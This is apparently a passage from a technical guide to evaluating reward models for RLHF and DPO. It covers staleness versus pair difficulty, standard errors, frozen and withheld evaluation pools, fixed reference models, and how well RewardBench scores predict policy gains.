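A gap between the two scores is a clear warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Bai and colleagues point out that both reward models may fail in the same way. The two halves came from the same crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions and compared responses from the same early models. If the crowdworkers liked web links and rarely checked them, both reward models will have learned to score responses with links higher. The halves are also equally old, so as the policy moves away from the early responses, both reward models can become less accurate while their scores still agree.

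In one of the researchers' own tests, the reward models made a kind of error that splitting the data would probably not reveal. Asked how a US presidential election works, one response admits not knowing, while the other explains the process fluently but gets the number of electors wrong. The reward models strongly preferred the second, although the first counts as better in the test. All three of the models' confident mistakes on this test followed the same pattern.

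People can check a reward model more directly by comparing checkpoints of the policy. If the reward model scores a later checkpoint 1 point higher, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. When Bai and colleagues made this comparison, the policies improved, but not by the predicted amounts. The check needs new human judgements, so Wolf and colleagues used a gold reward model in their simulation instead, which let them compare whole distributions of scores.

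### Harder pairs or a stale reward model

A reward model can be less accurate on newer pairs without being out of date. In the Anthropic example mentioned earlier, a single reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 74% for responses from the original model to 70% for best-of-16 responses and 67% for responses from RLHF policies. That reward model had trained on pairs from all three sources, and the RLHF policies' responses were no newer than some of those in its training data.

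A shortage of training pairs can't explain the fall from 74% to 70% either, because the crowdworkers had compared more best-of-16 responses than responses from the original model. It may have contributed to the fall from 70% to 67%, because there were far fewer comparisons of responses from RLHF policies. The most likely cause is that better responses are closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a reward model with the true scores would match only 74% of labels when the two responses' scores differ by 1.05, and 67% when they differ by 0.71. A drop of a third in the typical difference would therefore be enough to explain the whole fall from 74% to 67%.

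To measure staleness, developers need to test an old and a refreshed reward model on the same new pairs. The next table illustrates this with invented figures. Each pool has 1,000 pairs, and the refreshed model has trained on both old and new pairs.

| Invented example | Frozen pool of old pairs | Newly held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 74% | 61% |
| Refreshed reward model | 72% | 68% |

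On the newly held-out pairs, the refreshed model scores 7 points higher than the old one. Both models judged the same pairs, so the gap can't come from difficulty and measures how stale the old model had become. On the frozen pool, the refreshed model scores 2 points lower than the old one, which suggests that it has forgotten something. The refreshed model also scores 4 points lower on new pairs than on old ones, although its training data included both kinds. That indicates that the new pairs are harder or that labellers agree on them less often. A developer who tested only the old model would see a 13-point drop from the frozen pool to the new pairs and might blame all of it on staleness.

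If the refreshed model trained on more pairs in total, some of its 7-point advantage may come from the extra data. Training another reward model on a mixture no larger than the old dataset would show how much.

Small differences may also be due to chance. For an accuracy of 74% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is

√(0.74 · 0.26 / 1,000) = 0.014,

or 1.4 points. The 4-point difference in difficulty compares two separate sets of pairs, so its standard error is larger, at about 2.0 points, and the evidence for it is only borderline.

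When two reward models judge the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 150 pairs in the frozen pool, with the old model right on 85 and the refreshed model on 65, the refreshed model's 2-point loss has a standard error of 1.2 points and could well be due to chance. If they disagree on 200 of the new pairs, with the refreshed model right on 135 and the old model on 65, the 7-point gain is about five times its standard error.

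These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If 1,000 pairs come from 250 conversations, and a reward model tends to be right or wrong throughout a conversation, the standard errors could be up to twice as large.

### Why a frozen pool ages

A frozen pool lets developers compare reward models from different years, but it becomes less useful as the models improve. Its pairs come from old policies, and later reward models get most of the clear ones right. A growing share of their remaining errors are disagreements with noisy labels, which even a perfect reward model couldn't avoid.

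Fixed reference responses also become less useful as the policy improves. A policy as good as its reference wins 50% of comparisons, and an improvement of 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale raises this to 62%. If the policy is already 3 points ahead, the same improvement raises its win rate only from 95% to 97%, so detecting it takes several times as many comparisons.

Malik and colleagues found signs of ageing in the first version of RewardBench. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the second version. Scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for outside reward models than for those the researchers had trained, which may mean that other developers had tuned their models to the first version. But some of the drop comes from the new format, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response from four options instead of two. A reward model with an independent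 90% chance of beating each wrong response would get only 73% of such questions right.

Developers can keep a frozen evaluation pool and also withhold some of each round's new preference pairs from training. The new pairs keep the evaluation difficult, but using them alone would make comparison over time impossible. Developers can test a refreshed reward model on the frozen pool to see whether it has lost old abilities, and on the withheld pairs to see how well it judges recent responses. Scoring an old reward model on the same withheld pairs shows whether it has become stale.

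The developers should draw the slice at random, by prompt or conversation, before any filtering or training. If they first discard pairs with small margins, the slice will be easier than the responses the policy writes. Once a newer slice is available, they can add the old one to the frozen pool or release it for training, but not both.

Labels in the evaluation slice can't be used to train the reward model. Anthropic's weekly rounds averaged about 4,400 comparisons. Holding back 5%, as the researchers' standard split did, would leave 220 pairs for evaluation and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Holding back 1,000 would take almost a quarter of the round. When Bai and colleagues needed more precise measurements of their reward models' predicted probabilities, they held back 35% of their earlier data. A developer who collects data weekly can combine slices from several rounds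 and accept that only large changes will be detectable right away.

Even newly collected evaluation pairs come from the policy as it was at the start of the round. The policy may have changed considerably by the end, so the developers also need a small sample of labelled pairs from the finished policy.

### Keeping the reference fixed

With DPO, changing the reference model between rounds can produce a false result even if the evaluation pool stays the same. The policy's implicit margin on a pair measures how much more strongly the policy favours the winner than the reference model does, so a new reference can change the margin even if the policy hasn't changed.

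Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages, first on harmlessness and then on helpfulness. They used the model from the end of the first stage as the reference for training in the second, but always used the original model as the reference for evaluation. The average margin on held-out harmlessness pairs fell from 0.925 after the first stage to 0.707 after the second, so the policy kept about three quarters of what it had gained.

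Using the training reference for evaluation as well would have made the second figure 0.707 − 0.925 = −0.218. The drop from 0.925 to below zero would have looked as if the second stage had reversed the first, when in fact the policy only favours harmless responses less strongly than it did one stage earlier.

How much the policy forgot depended on the data and the order of training. When helpfulness training came first, the helpfulness margin fell by 69% after harmlessness training. On another dataset, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 after helpfulness training. The averages also hid differences between pairs, some of which lost margin while others gained. Frozen-pool results are therefore worth recording for each objective and each pair. Forgetting may be milder in an ordinary refresh round, which usually keeps the same objectives.

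When people or judges compare responses directly, they compare the policy's responses with a reference model's, and developers eventually have to replace the reference with a stronger model. They can link win rates against the old and new references by comparing the two references with each other. If a policy beats the old reference 95% of the time and the new reference beats the old one 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the policy will beat the new reference 68% of the time. People's preferences may not fit a single scale, so developers should test at least one policy against both references before they retire the old one.

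### What a reward model's score predicts

A reward model can do well on a clean pool and still fail to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues tested this with RewardBench 2, which covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several correct answers. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results of this selection.

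Results with PPO were much less predictable. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies about as good as the DPO version of Tülu 3, which averaged 60.3.

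Some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy. These were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but was fine-tuned differently. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts from the one used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

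Each PPO result comes from the best checkpoint across several training settings. Selecting the best checkpoint makes the results look better than a single run would and hides any decline later in training, so the reward models may differ more than these results show. The benchmark's responses come from 20 other models or from people, but Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on the policy's own responses matters more.

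Developers can therefore use a pool of pairs to identify a poor reward model, but not to choose reliably among decent ones for PPO. To make that choice, they have to train a policy with each reward model and ask people to compare the policies' responses to held-out prompts. The same evaluation should include tests of general ability, because a policy's win rate can rise while its other skills decline.
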